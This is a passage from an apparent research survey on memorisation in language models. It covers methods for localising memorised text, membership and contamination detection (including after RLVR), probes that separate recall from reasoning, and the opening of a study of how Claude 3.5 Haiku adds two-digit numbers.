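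Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, applied word replacement to GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model. They collected 442 passages that passed the prefix test with 50 tokens of prompt and 50 of continuation, and studied a sample of these. They replaced the prompt tokens one at a time with random ones. In one passage, replacing "email" shortened the exact match by 45 tokens, although the word came about 20 tokens before the continuation. On average, tokens near the end of the prompt mattered most, and memorised passages were harder to disrupt than others.

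When a replacement did stop the recitation, the model usually wrote something else that made sense. Given a changed prompt from a newsletter sign-up form, for example, it described the newsletter instead of reciting the terms of use. The exact-match count exaggerates some of these effects because it stops at the first wrong token. In a notice from the magazine *The Nation*, the model wrote "03" instead of "three actions" and then recited the rest of the text, but this counts as a match of zero tokens.

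### Rare words and one attention head

Stoehr and colleagues also looked for the weights involved in recitation. Each layer of a language model has attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's state separately. The researchers calculated how sensitive the loss on each passage was to each weight. The lower layers accounted for a larger share of this sensitivity in memorised passages than in other passages.

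One attention head in layer 1 attended mostly to rare tokens, such as "Washington" and "Subscribe" in the newsletter form. Its attention to a token had a correlation of −0.97 with how common the token was. Stoehr and colleagues suggested that the model might use a passage's rare words as a signature to look it up.

The evidence for this idea is thin. The correlation was calculated over all the study's passages, and the model had memorised only a small minority of them. The head therefore seems to attend to rare words whether or not the model is reciting. Activation patching in the same study also pointed to other components.

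Their fine-tuning experiment is better evidence that they had found weights that matter for recitation. They trained the model to stop reciting memorised passages while keeping its output on other passages the same, and let only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients change. This worked at least as well as changing all the weights, while changing a random 0.1% did not work.

### Copying internal states between runs

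Activation patching needs two runs of the same model. Suppose that in run A the model recites a passage, and in run B one word of the prompt is different and it does not. The researcher copies one internal state from run A into run B, lets the model finish, and checks whether the memorised token comes back. A convenient measure is the readout's raw score for the memorised token minus its score for the strongest rival. Let this be +4 in run A and −2 in run B. Copying different states might give these results:

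| State copied from run A into run B | Score difference | Share of the gap restored |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3, at the changed word | +2.5 | 75% |
| Layer 3, at the last token | −2.0 | 0% |
| Layer 9, at the changed word | −1.4 | 10% |
| Layer 9, at the last token | +3.4 | 90% |

The share restored in the top row is (2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 75%. The pattern suggests that the relevant information is at the changed word in layer 3 and has moved to the last token by layer 9. The researcher can also copy states from run B into run A to see which ones are necessary for the recitation. But copying in either direction doesn't show what the copied state contains. It might identify a particular passage, or only indicate that the text is a sign-up form.

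Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, used patching on models from the open Pythia family. They continued training a 160-million-parameter model with new passages inserted, and trained a matching model without them. While the first model recited a passage, they replaced the state of one prompt token at one layer with a state from random text. Many recited tokens did not depend on the prompt, which suggests that the prompt did not trigger the whole passage at once. For instance, a closing bracket depended on its opening bracket, and a direct object on the verb before it. Where a token did depend on the prompt, the information was spread over several prompt tokens, and no single state accounted for the whole passage.

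Huang and colleagues concluded that the model may memorise only some of the tokens and produce the rest using its ordinary language ability. Their patching results only partly support this. The researchers left the already recited tokens in place, so the model could have retrieved the next token from those instead of from the prompt. They also replaced only one state at a time, which would miss any information that several prompt tokens each carried.

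The twin model provides clearer evidence. It correctly predicted about 25% of the memorised tokens, although it had never seen the passages. For the remaining tokens, Huang and colleagues copied states into the twin from the model that had memorised the passages. Copying the last layer's states made the twin produce the next memorised token 85% of the time, but copying almost never made it produce four in a row. The prompt's states evidently don't contain the whole continuation, and the model needs its own weights to produce the rest.

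Those weights were not very distinctive either. In most layers, over half of the copies that worked also worked when the twin processed the copied input with its own attention or feed-forward block. The share was only about 30% in a few low layers, so those layers are the most likely place for the memorised information. Even there, the researchers could not fully isolate the information needed for a single token.

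### Starting and continuing a recitation

A model may use different components to begin reciting a memorised passage than to continue it. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, tried to separate the two in GPT-Neo 125M, using 4,047 Wikipedia passages that it recited perfectly. They shortened each prompt until the model no longer followed the original text. At this point, a single token determines whether the model recites the passage or writes something new.

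To study how recitation starts, the researchers paired a shortened prompt after which the model did not choose the memorised token with a similar prompt after which it did choose that token. For example, the model preferred "who" to the memorised full stop after "Kim Woon-sung is a South Korean fencer", but preferred the full stop after "Seong Nak-gun is a South Korean sprinter". To study how recitation continues, they compared two versions of the same prompt, one with the memorised next word added and one with the model's preferred word added.

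They then searched for a circuit, here the smallest set of connections between components that reproduces most of the effect of swapping every state between the two runs. The circuit for starting had 141 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections and reproduced 95% of the effect. The circuit for continuing had 14 and reproduced 98%.

The starting circuit also controlled continuation. When Lasy and colleagues swapped the states along its 141 connections in the continuing task, accuracy on the memorised token fell from 97% to about 13%, as low as when they swapped all the states. The 14-connection circuit reproduced only 41% of the effect on the starting task. The researchers suggest that a small trigger circuit controls when the model uses memorised content, while the stored text is spread through the model.

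The prompt pairs may not isolate memorisation. In the starting task, the second prompt leads to the right token but not to a recitation, so the circuit may only make the model write a full stop instead of "who". In one of the continuing examples, the memorised word after "a Pakistani field" is "hockey", which the model could easily predict without having memorised the article. The two prompts in each continuing pair also differ only in their last word, and 14 connections may be enough to carry that word to the output.

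The circuits did work on other kinds of text when used to stop a recitation. On GitHub code, the continuing circuit lowered accuracy on the memorised token from 78% to 10%, but when used to restart a recitation, it raised accuracy only from 10% to 13%. Lasy and colleagues think blocking may work by promoting alternative tokens rather than by targeting memorisation. The circuits also performed poorly when the researchers replaced states with zeros or averages. They point out that such replacements can disrupt any model, but the evidence for these circuits still depends on carefully matched prompts. Matching the prompts is also important in more recent work that uses patching to look for circuits behind memorised benchmark answers.

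### Guessed and recalled passages

Some of the disagreement about where memorisation happens may come from treating all recited passages alike. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) separated passages whose continuation is largely predictable from the prompt, such as repetitive text, from those the model must recall. They trained image classifiers on maps of the attention between tokens in three Pythia models with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters. If a way of sorting passages reflects real differences in how the model uses attention, a classifier should be able to learn it from these maps.

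The classifier learned to sort passages into three classes (guessed, recalled and not memorised) quite well. Its F1 score, which counts both missed and false classifications and has a maximum of 100%, was 89.0% for the worst class. An earlier scheme with four classes, including one for passages memorised from only a few copies, reached 64.7%. Fewer classes make the task easier, but the three-class scheme still did better than every four-class one after an adjustment for this.

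The poor result for passages with few copies agrees with what Huang and colleagues found when they checked such passages by hand. Of the apparently rare passages that a Pythia model had memorised, 54% followed a template whose variable parts were usually in the prompt, and 21% were variants of other text in the training data. The others were mostly patterns such as number sequences.

In the largest model, the attention maps for guessed passages were most distinctive in the lower layers, where they showed direct links between repeated stretches of text. The maps for recalled passages were most distinctive in the last few layers, where each token attended to the few before it. Dentan and colleagues use this to reinterpret the attention head that Stoehr and colleagues found in layer 1. More than half of the passages in the earlier study were code, which is easier to guess because of its strict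 syntax.

That may explain the particular head, but probably not the general importance of the lower layers. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* left out code and repetitive passages and still found that the lower layers were the most involved in both memorising and forgetting. Changing a small set of weights, mostly in those layers, removed memorised passages from the final model. This study tracked weight changes during training, while Dentan and colleagues looked at attention in the finished model. Both could be right if the lower layers store much of the text and the upper layers help turn it into exact words. But Dentan and colleagues did not disable any part of the model, so their maps show where attention differs between guessed and recalled passages, which is not necessarily where the model recalls the text.

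### Testing localisation methods

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, tested localisation methods on cases with a known answer. They chose a random 0.1% or 1% of a model's neurons (the individual units of its feed-forward blocks) and trained only the weights attached to them until the model had memorised a new sentence. They did this separately for each of 156 sentences about things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. They then checked how many of the chosen neurons each method found.

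Their other test used passages that the models had memorised in pretraining, where nobody knows which neurons store each passage. They switched off the neurons that a method had picked for one passage and measured how many of that passage's tokens the model still predicted correctly. They also checked the other memorised passages, because switching off the right neurons for one passage should leave the others intact.

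The table gives the results for Pythia 2.8B when each method could pick 0.5% of the neurons in a layer. In the planting test, the researchers had trained 0.1% of the neurons.

| Method | Planted neurons found | Accuracy lost on the target passage (points) | Accuracy lost on other memorised passages (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 86.7% | 53.2 | 10.5 |
| Slimming | 73.9% | 45.1 | 7.0 |
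| Activations | 52.5% | 25.5 | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 30.2% | 30.3 | 2.1 |
| Zero-out | 26.6% | 25.9 | 2.5 |
| Random choice | 0.5% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Hard Concrete and Slimming search for a small set of neurons with which the model can still recite the passage. Activations picks the neurons that contribute most strongly during the recitation. Zero-out switches off one neuron at a time and picks the neurons whose removal most impairs the recitation. Zero-out did badly even though it measures each neuron's effect directly, presumably because removing one neuron may have little effect when others can compensate.

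All the methods did far better than chance, which is evidence that localisation works to some extent, but it was less precise than the top scores suggest. In the larger Pythia 6.9B, switching off the neurons that Hard Concrete picked lowered the target passage's score by 57.7 points, but it also lowered the score for the other memorised passages by 14.7. In GPT-2 XL, removing the neurons for one postal address damaged other addresses, and there was similar overlap among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Either the method picked the wrong neurons, or the model uses the same neurons for related passages, in which case no method could separate them.

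Stopping a model from reciting a passage by switching off neurons doesn't prove that those neurons store it. They may instead handle a general step that the recitation needs. When Chang and colleagues switched off neurons only in the lowest layer they tested, the model lost much of the target passage but also much of the others. Measuring the damage to other passages helps to expose such cases, but only if researchers check enough passages.

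The table also shows that the two tests can rank methods differently. Activations found more of the planted neurons than integrated gradients, 52.5% against 30.2%, but deleting the neurons it picked removed less of the target passage. The deletion test alone would therefore favour integrated gradients. The tests use different passages, so this isn't a strict contradiction, and Chang and colleagues found broadly the same ranking of methods across all their settings. Still, a method's deletion score is a poor substitute for checking its answers against a known location.

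Deleting a passage by retraining the weights is even weaker evidence of where the model stores it. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work by Peter Hase and others, who argued that success at editing a model's knowledge is unrelated to whether the editor has found where the model stores it. Retraining can change a model's answer by altering weights that had little to do with the original answer. Switching neurons off is less likely to do this, which is why Chang and colleagues chose that method.

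A passage may also survive an apparently successful deletion. Huang and colleagues tested three published deletion methods on GPT-Neo 125M by slightly changing the prompts, such as by moving the point where the prompt ended or swapping a word for a similar one. These changes lengthened the longest match between the model's output and the supposedly deleted text by 10 to 15 tokens on average. For two of the methods, the model could still recite 22% of passages in full with the original prompts and 56% with the changed ones. The methods had blocked one way of retrieving the text, so their success on the original prompts revealed little about where the model stored it.

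The planting test avoids these problems but is artificial. The researchers chose the neurons at random and forced the model to use them, whereas pretraining can spread a passage across any of the weights. They considered only feed-forward blocks, although attention also seems to contribute. For naturally memorised passages, switching off neurons across many layers generally deleted more than switching off the same number in one layer. A method that finds 87% of planted neurons may therefore do much worse on a naturally memorised passage.

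### Memory or a supplied document

Input attribution scores only the words in the prompt, so it cannot identify the training document a passage came from. It may show that "email" triggers the recitation of a sign-up form, but thousands of training documents could contain both that word and the form. To find the document, an investigator would have to search the training data for the recited text.

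Similarly, input attribution can give a low score to a document that supports the answer. Many AI systems look up documents and add them to the prompt, and developers use input attribution to check which ones an answer relies on. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a page that correctly says the command df.append() works in version 1 of pandas, a data analysis library. If the model already learned this in training, removing the page may lower the probability of the right answer only from, say, 0.98 to 0.97. The page's score is then close to zero, like that of an irrelevant page.

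Trinh and colleagues tested four attribution methods on models before and after fine-tuning them on some of the supporting text. For Llama 3 8B, the agreement between the two sets of passage rankings was 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings. The researchers regard this as a failure because a passage that supports the answer should keep its rank whether or not the model has also learned its contents. But if the score is meant to measure how much the model depends on a passage, it should fall for passages the model has learned, because the model needs them less. A low score therefore does not prove that a passage is irrelevant or that the model did not use it.

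They also tried to use the methods to identify the source of the information. Their dataset has 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with equal numbers of passages from the fine-tuning data and from text held out of it. They adapted the methods to label a relevant passage as already known if the answer barely depended on it, and as new otherwise. None of the methods could reliably tell known passages from new ones. *Disentangling In-Weight and In-Context Learning for Contributive Attribution*, an earlier poster on the same project, describes the scores as close to random.

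This failure may be partly due to the test. Its labels record whether a passage was in the fine-tuning data, not whether the model used it to answer. The researchers kept only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without any passages, so it may have had little need for the held-out passages either. If so, a low score for a held-out passage would correctly reflect how little the model depended on it, but the test would count the score as an error.

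Supplying a document that contradicts what the model learned in training would separate the sources more directly, because the answer would show which one the model used. It would still not show which source the model used with the original document, because a model may follow a document that contradicts its training but rely on memory when the two agree.

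## Probing internal states for signs of training data

Probing tries to read information from a model's internal states, whereas activation patching changes them. Researchers have trained probes to detect whether a text was in a model's training data, and whether a question calls for recall or reasoning. Some of these probes are almost perfectly accurate, but an accurate probe shows only that the internal states differ between two groups of texts. The model may not use that difference when it answers.

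### Training a probe

To train a probe for membership, a researcher collects texts that were in the training data (members) and texts that were not (non-members). The researcher runs each text through the model, keeping the model's weights fixed, and records the internal state at one layer, either at the last token or averaged over all tokens. A linear probe multiplies each number in the state by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. With h for the state, w for the probe's weights and b for the constant,

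score = w · h + b

probability that the text is a member = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−score</sup>)

Training adjusts w and b until members get high probabilities and non-members get low ones. Suppose the state has only two numbers, and training has produced w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1. A member with the state (2, −1) scores 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82. A non-member with the state (0.5, 1) scores 0.75 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.25, which gives 0.56.

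Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1.0. The two texts above count as a success because the member scored higher, although a cut-off at 50% would label both as members. Researchers normally train a separate probe for each layer and calculate its AUROC on texts they kept out of its training.

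### Shuffled labels and blind classifiers

Real internal states contain a thousand numbers or more, so a probe trained on a few hundred texts can fit even random labels. To check for this, researchers shuffle the labels and train the probe again. It may still fit its training texts perfectly, but it should score about 0.5 on held-out texts. A clearly higher score points to a fault in the procedure, such as trying many layers and choosing the one that scores best on the held-out texts.

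Shuffling the labels cannot reveal a bad choice of texts. If all the members date from before 2020 and all the non-members from later, a probe can score well by picking up on the date. Shuffling also breaks the link between label and date, so the control still scores the expected 0.5. A blind classifier can detect this problem. It is trained on the real labels using only the text, often just as word counts, without access to the model. If it scores well, the two groups can easily be told apart from the text alone.

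In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) examined eight datasets used to test membership detectors. On every one, a blind method, which ignores the model, did better than the best published detector. In WikiMIA, for example, the members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 and the non-members are pages from 2023 or later. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of non-members, the best detector caught 43.2% of members. Looking for the latest date in each text caught 52.3%, and word counts caught 94.7%. A shorter time gap reduced the problem but did not remove it. Research papers from March 2023, the month GPT-4 came out, were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a formatting command for one conference.

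*OLMo-Detect* avoids this by pairing members with non-members of similar quality, date and vocabulary. A word-count classifier scored within 0.02 of guessing on each of the test's nine kinds of text. Of the 18 detectors tested, most of which use the model's token probabilities, the best averaged only 0.68. One of the two detectors with this score, among the simplest tested, compares the model's loss on a text with how far an ordinary file compressor can shrink it. When members were picked without matching, some scores rose and others fell, by as much as 0.42. Poor matching can therefore hide a real signal or create a false one.

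Scores also varied widely between kinds of text, which the averages don't show. The better detectors averaged 0.88 on GSM8K questions that OLMo 2 had seen in midtraining, but only 0.57 on web pages about mathematics. Repetition did not explain the pattern, since some of the most repeated texts were among the harder to detect.

A blind classifier can rule out only the differences it can detect. Word counts may not reveal that a paragraph describes an event from 2023 if it contains no date or telltale name, but a language model's internal states might. A membership probe should beat the blind classifier, but doing so does not prove that it has found a trace of training.

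### Membership probes

In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) used both controls. They trained probes on the internal states of Alibaba's open model Qwen2-7B, using a newer and harder version of WikiMIA. The AUROC peaked at 0.78 around layer 20, well above the blind classifier's. But the members and non-members still come from opposite sides of a cut-off date, so the probe may have been detecting the date better than word counts could.

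The researchers also tested Tulu 3, an open model whose post-training data is public. The members came from two collections in that data, Aya (instructions in many languages) and WildChat (conversations with a chatbot), and the non-members were held out. No cut-off date separates these groups. The probes scored between 0.54 and 0.61 in their best layers, not much better than guessing. The better detectors in *OLMo-Detect* averaged 0.59 on Aya and 0.62 on WildChat without using internal states. The comparison is rough because the models and samples were different, but it gives no sign that internal states reveal much more about membership than outputs do.

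A probe can also miss training that is known to have happened. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned Tulu 2 7B on olympiad mathematics problems and trained membership probes on the result. The probes scored between 0.30 and 0.55 depending on the layer, no better than before the fine-tuning, while a detector based on the model's loss reached 0.61. The researchers attribute this to the small number of problems, 32 members and 32 non-members at a time. A negative probe result is therefore weak evidence that a text was absent from training, especially when the probe was trained on few examples.

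### Decodable and used information

Because of this, Dai and colleagues turned to probes that predict a text's next token rather than whether the text was in the training data. A state may contain information about the next token that the model's own readout does not use in its prediction. To measure this, they calculated three losses for each token, each being −ln of the probability given to the correct token, in nats.

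- The baseline loss comes from a classifier that knows only how common each token is.
- The probe loss comes from a linear probe trained to predict the next token from the state at one layer.
- The readout loss comes from applying the model's own readout directly to that layer's state, skipping the layers in between.

They then define three quantities for each layer:

decodable information, D = baseline loss − probe loss

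used information, U = baseline loss − readout loss

gap, G = D − U = readout loss − probe loss

Suppose the baseline gives the correct token a probability of 0.25%, the probe gives it 8.2% and the readout gives it 1.8%. The losses are 6.0, 2.5 and 4.0 nats, so D is 3.5, U is 2.0 and the gap is 1.5. The state therefore contains information about the next token that the readout cannot yet extract from this layer.

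To find the effect of training on members, the researchers compare how much each quantity changed for members and for non-members. In this invented example, both groups start with the losses above:

| Texts | Probe loss, before and after | Readout loss, before and after | Change in D | Change in U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 2.5, 2.5 | 4.0, 3.6 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Non-members | 2.5, 2.5 | 4.0, 3.9 | 0 | +0.1 |
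| Difference | | | 0 | +0.3 |

Here training has added no decodable information about the members, but the readout now extracts 0.3 nats more from their states than it would with general improvement alone.

"Used information" has a narrower meaning here than drawing on training data for an answer. It measures how well the readout predicts the next token from one layer's state, whether that prediction comes from a memorised passage or from ordinary grammar. In the early layers, where U was below zero, a large gap may reflect a difference in format, because the readout is designed for states in the format of the last layer. D is a minimum, because a linear probe can miss information that a more complex one would find.

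In Tulu 2, supervised fine-tuning on competition problems and their solutions increased both D and U more for members than for non-members, and the differences grew with more passes through the data. Dai and colleagues also studied a detection method in which the investigator trains the model further, rewarding it for reconstructing the suspected texts. This training generally lowered U, but less for members. In the last layer, the two groups differed by about 0.2 nats in U but hardly at all in D, so a researcher looking only at decodable information would have missed the effect.

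### A clean test after reinforcement learning

Most tests for contamination look for text that a model predicts unusually well. This makes sense for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, but less obviously for RLVR, which rewards only the final answer. To see whether these tests still work for RLVR, Dai and colleagues took 128 questions from MATH-500 that Qwen2-7B solved in some but not all of 32 attempts. They mixed 64 of these into a set of 640 questions for RLVR and held out the other 64. For comparison, they gave another copy of the model supervised fine-tuning, showing it each of the first 64 questions as many times as in RLVR.

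| Model | AUROC of the loss-based detector |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.491 |
| Fine-tuning, one pass | 0.661 |
| Fine-tuning, two passes | 0.908 |
| RLVR, one pass | 0.493 |
| RLVR, two passes | 0.494 |

A second standard detector, which uses only the least likely tokens in each text, gave almost the same results. Loss-based detectors could tell most members from non-members after two passes of fine-tuning, but performed at about chance level after RLVR.

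The RLVR had nonetheless affected the model. Its accuracy on the whole training set rose from 54.9% in the first pass to 71.8% in the second, and for 59 of the 64 members, at least one attempt changed the weights. The researchers then sampled 32 answers to each test question. Accuracy on the members had risen from 14.1% to 17.0%, while accuracy on the non-members had fallen from 13.2% to 8.8%, widening the gap from 0.9 to 8.2 percentage points.

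The detector failed because RLVR changed the loss on members and non-members almost equally. The reward did not depend on the written reference solution, and the model became worse at predicting it. After two passes, the loss had risen by 0.56 nats for members and by nearly the same amount for non-members, a difference of less than 0.01. Fine-tuning produced a difference of 0.16 nats, with the lower loss on members.

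The accuracy result is less certain than the detector result. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.8 to 15.9 points, so the true gap may be tiny. The gap widened more because accuracy fell on non-members than because it rose on members. The experiment also used one small set of questions and a short training run. A gap of 8.2 points doesn't prove that the model had memorised any answers, because training on a question can also improve the model's method for answering it.

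A clean result from a loss-based test is evidence that the model has not learned to predict that particular text, but it does not rule out that the model trained on the question or that its benchmark score is contaminated. A developer could include benchmark questions in RLVR by accident, and an outsider who ran such a test on the reference solutions would find nothing. Dai and colleagues chose older models partly because the pretraining data of newer ones may already include such benchmarks, as researchers suspect is the case for Qwen2.5-Math.

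The results in *OLMo-Detect* don't necessarily contradict this. The better detectors averaged 0.90 on GSM8K questions from OLMo 2's RLVR data, but OLMo 2 had also trained on GSM8K questions in midtraining, where it learned to predict the text itself. The detectors may have been picking up that earlier exposure.

Other researchers have designed detectors specifically for reinforcement learning. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) introduced one that looks for unusually uniform reasoning on training questions, but it scored only 0.47 in *OLMo-Detect*. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) instead compares a model with its version from before RLVR, looking for questions on which its success rate or behaviour has changed. This measures the right thing, but few outsiders have access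 to the earlier version of a commercial model.

A model's internal states might show signs of training data that its loss does not. In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) blanked out key details in each question and measured how the model's states shifted, compared with the shift for similar questions. They also measured how much the states varied when they reworded the blanked question. A score combining both measures reached an AUROC of 0.80 on one model trained with reinforcement learning, but only 0.63 and 0.54 on two others. Each test had just 30 members and 30 non-members, so random guessing would often score anywhere from 0.35 to 0.65.

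The groups in that study also came from different sources. The members were olympiad-level problems from each model's training data, and the non-members were from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. One standard detector scored 0.26 on the model with the 0.80 score, so it ranked non-members above members about three times in four. A result so far below chance suggests that the two sets differ in wording or difficulty. The 0.80 may therefore partly reflect the choice of problems, and it remains unclear whether internal states can reliably reveal RLVR contamination.

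### Recall and reasoning

Membership means only that the model was exposed to a text during training. A probe that distinguishes recall from reasoning would be more useful for understanding how the model produced an answer. It could read the model's internal state at the end of the question, before the model has written anything, so it would also work for answers without a reasoning trace.

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, reported that one direction in a model's internal states separates the two. They found it by subtracting averages:

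r = average state on reasoning questions − average state on recall questions

A question's position along r then indicates how much the model's internal state for that question resembles its states for the reasoning questions. The researchers studied four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The reasoning questions included GSM8K and a version of it in other languages. The recall questions included PopQA, a set of factual questions, and the humanities part of a Chinese exam. The researchers used GPT-4o to divide MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, by scoring each question from 0 for pure recall to 1 for reasoning.

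The direction separated the two groups across subjects and languages. Programming tasks, which need both abilities, fell near the boundary. Positions along the direction correlated with GPT-4o's scores at 0.84 in Llama 3 8B and 0.75 in Mistral 7B.

Hong and colleagues take the consistency across subjects and languages as evidence that the direction reflects more than vocabulary. The consistency is some evidence of this, but mathematics problems contain numbers in every language. GPT-4o was also instructed to add 0.5 to the score of any question that contained numerical values or percentages, so a direction that merely detected numbers would correlate with the scores too.

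The direction may also distinguish factual questions from calculations without showing whether an answer draws on particular training examples. Hong and colleagues define memorisation as failing to generalise to altered versions of a familiar problem, and they did not check which questions were in the models' training data. One of their example recall questions asks for the capital of the USA, a fact that appears in very many documents. They acknowledge that their definition may not match counterfactual memorisation.

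### Word counts and a rotated direction

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, repeated the comparison with stricter controls on a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. An initial comparison of MATH-500 with PopQA was useless because question length alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.994. Nabi then compiled 400 questions of similar length, 200 from two mathematics tests and 200 from two tests of factual knowledge.

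| Classifier | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on all 1,024 numbers in the state | 99.75% | 1.00 |
| Single direction, from the difference in averages | 99.75% | 1.00 |
| Weighted word counts, without the model | 96.00% | 0.99 |
| Length of the question | 64.75% | 0.66 |
| Probe with shuffled labels | 48.75% | 0.48 |

The shuffled labels gave the expected result, so the probe was not just fitting noise. But the blind classifier, which used word counts, got 384 questions right, nearly as many as the probe's 399. That leaves very little for the internal states to explain. The direction also had an AUROC of about 0.99 in the earliest layers, where the model has done little processing and the states still mostly reflect the words. Nabi therefore describes the labels as "factual recall" instead of memorisation and does not claim that the direction causes anything.

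Nabi also argues that the distinction is essentially one-dimensional, because the single direction does as well as the full probe. This conclusion is too strong, because both methods are almost perfect and the task is therefore too easy to show whether the rest of the state contains more information about the distinction.

The more novel finding concerns a version of the same model that someone else had trained further with reinforcement learning on GSM8K. A new probe trained on this version again reached 1.00, but its direction differed from the old probe's. The cosine between the two directions (1 if identical, 0 if at right angles) averaged about 0.45 across layers, an angle of roughly 63 degrees, and fell to 0.17 in the middle layers.

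Some of this apparent rotation may come from how the directions are estimated. Even within the original model, the directions found by the difference in averages and by the probe had an average cosine of only 0.85, and about 0.73 in the middle layers. When two groups are this easy to separate, many directions can separate them, and a small change in the states can produce a different estimate. Still, 0.45 is well below 0.85, and the states had changed a lot, with an average cosine of 0.49 between the two versions in the last layer.

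Researchers should therefore not assume that a direction still works after further training. Nabi did not report how well the old direction would classify questions in the new model, so any loss of accuracy from reusing it is unknown. The study also covers only one small model, one later version of it and 400 questions.

### Changing a direction

Reading a direction with a probe cannot show whether the model uses it. Suppose two numbers in an internal state are both high for factual questions, but later layers use only one of them. A probe could identify factual questions perfectly by reading the other number, but setting that number to zero would not change the model's answers.

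To see whether their direction affects answers, Hong and colleagues added a multiple of r to the states in one layer while the model answered:

new state = old state + α × r

A positive α, used for the reasoning tests, makes a state more like those of reasoning questions, and a negative α, used for the recall tests, makes it more like those of recall questions. The strength used was the one that worked best on separate questions. In Llama 3 8B, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 53.1% on GSM8K, from 24.2% to 33.5% on the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro, and from 41.1% to 48.3% on the recall part. Across four models and six tests, accuracy rose in 22 of 24 cases and stayed the same in the other two, although nine of the gains were smaller than two points.

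This is better evidence than the separation alone, particularly because opposite changes helped different kinds of question. It shows that the models' answers depend on something along this direction, but that may not be a switch between memory and reasoning. For example, adding r might make a model write out more steps, which would help with arithmetic whether or not the model had been reciting before. The paper also reports no comparison with random directions of the same size, which would show how much any such change can improve the answers after tuning.

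One follow-up test is less impressive than it looks. The researchers took 184 questions that Llama 3 8B had answered wrongly and for which the position of its internal state along r did not fit GPT-4o's score. Shifting the states to fit raised accuracy from 0% to 21%. But accuracy could not fall, because the model had answered all of these questions wrongly, and MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, so random new answers would get about 10% right.

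Another test bears more directly on memorised training data. It compares accuracy on GSM8K with accuracy on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers and other details in GSM8K questions. When Hong and colleagues suppressed the reasoning direction, accuracy fell more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, and slight suppression improved GSM8K accuracy a little. They suggest that the models had seen GSM8K in training and were partly answering from memory. That would explain the pattern, but so would GSM8K questions being easier. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a check of the training data or a model known not to have seen GSM8K.

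Dai and colleagues found a direction that was easy to identify but had little effect on detection. After fine-tuning Tulu 2, they subtracted the model's average state on non-members from its average state on members. Resampling the texts gave almost the same direction each time, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96. They then added the direction to the model's states to see whether members would become easier to detect. Adding it at one layer raised the detector's AUROC only to 0.56, an increase that could be chance, and adding it at four successive layers raised the AUROC to 0.60. The later layers largely cancelled the single-layer addition. By their measure, only 0.05 of it remained at the last layer, compared with 0.75 for a random direction.

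Researchers can also test the distinction between recall and reasoning by switching off parts of a model. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) identified the parts of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that were most active in each kind of task. Disabling the recall parts reduced recall by 15% and reasoning by 2%. Disabling the reasoning parts reduced reasoning by 14% and recall by 3%. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen parts reduced both by 2%. This design is stronger than adding a single direction, because general damage to the model would have harmed both abilities.

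The tasks themselves are weaker. Each kind had only 30 questions, so a 15% drop is about four or five questions. Some of the reasoning questions were also easy to answer from memory. In one, the model had to name the continent Paris is in, given that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe. As with the direction Hong and colleagues found, the recall parts may handle factual questions in general, including facts that no single training document supplied.

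Planted data, as in the *Hubble* models, would allow a more specific test. If suppressing a recall direction lowered accuracy on planted test questions in the model trained on them but not in its twin trained without them, that would be good evidence that the direction carries memorised training data. None of these studies made that comparison.

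## What written working does and does not show about arithmetic

The probing studies used mathematics questions as examples of reasoning, but a model could also answer some of them from stored sums. Capacity would not prevent this, because a table of answers to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 would take up only about 21,000 parameters at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured. Written working shows the steps, but it gives only the result of the small calculation within each step, so it does not show whether the model calculated that result or recalled it.

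### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a study of how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. They broke the model's internal states down into features, which are patterns that become active for something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. They then traced which features contributed to which others as the model produced its answer.

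"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two parallel paths for 36 + 59. One estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 contributes to one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which contributes to one for sums near 92. The other path works out only the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 leads to one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which leads to one for sums ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

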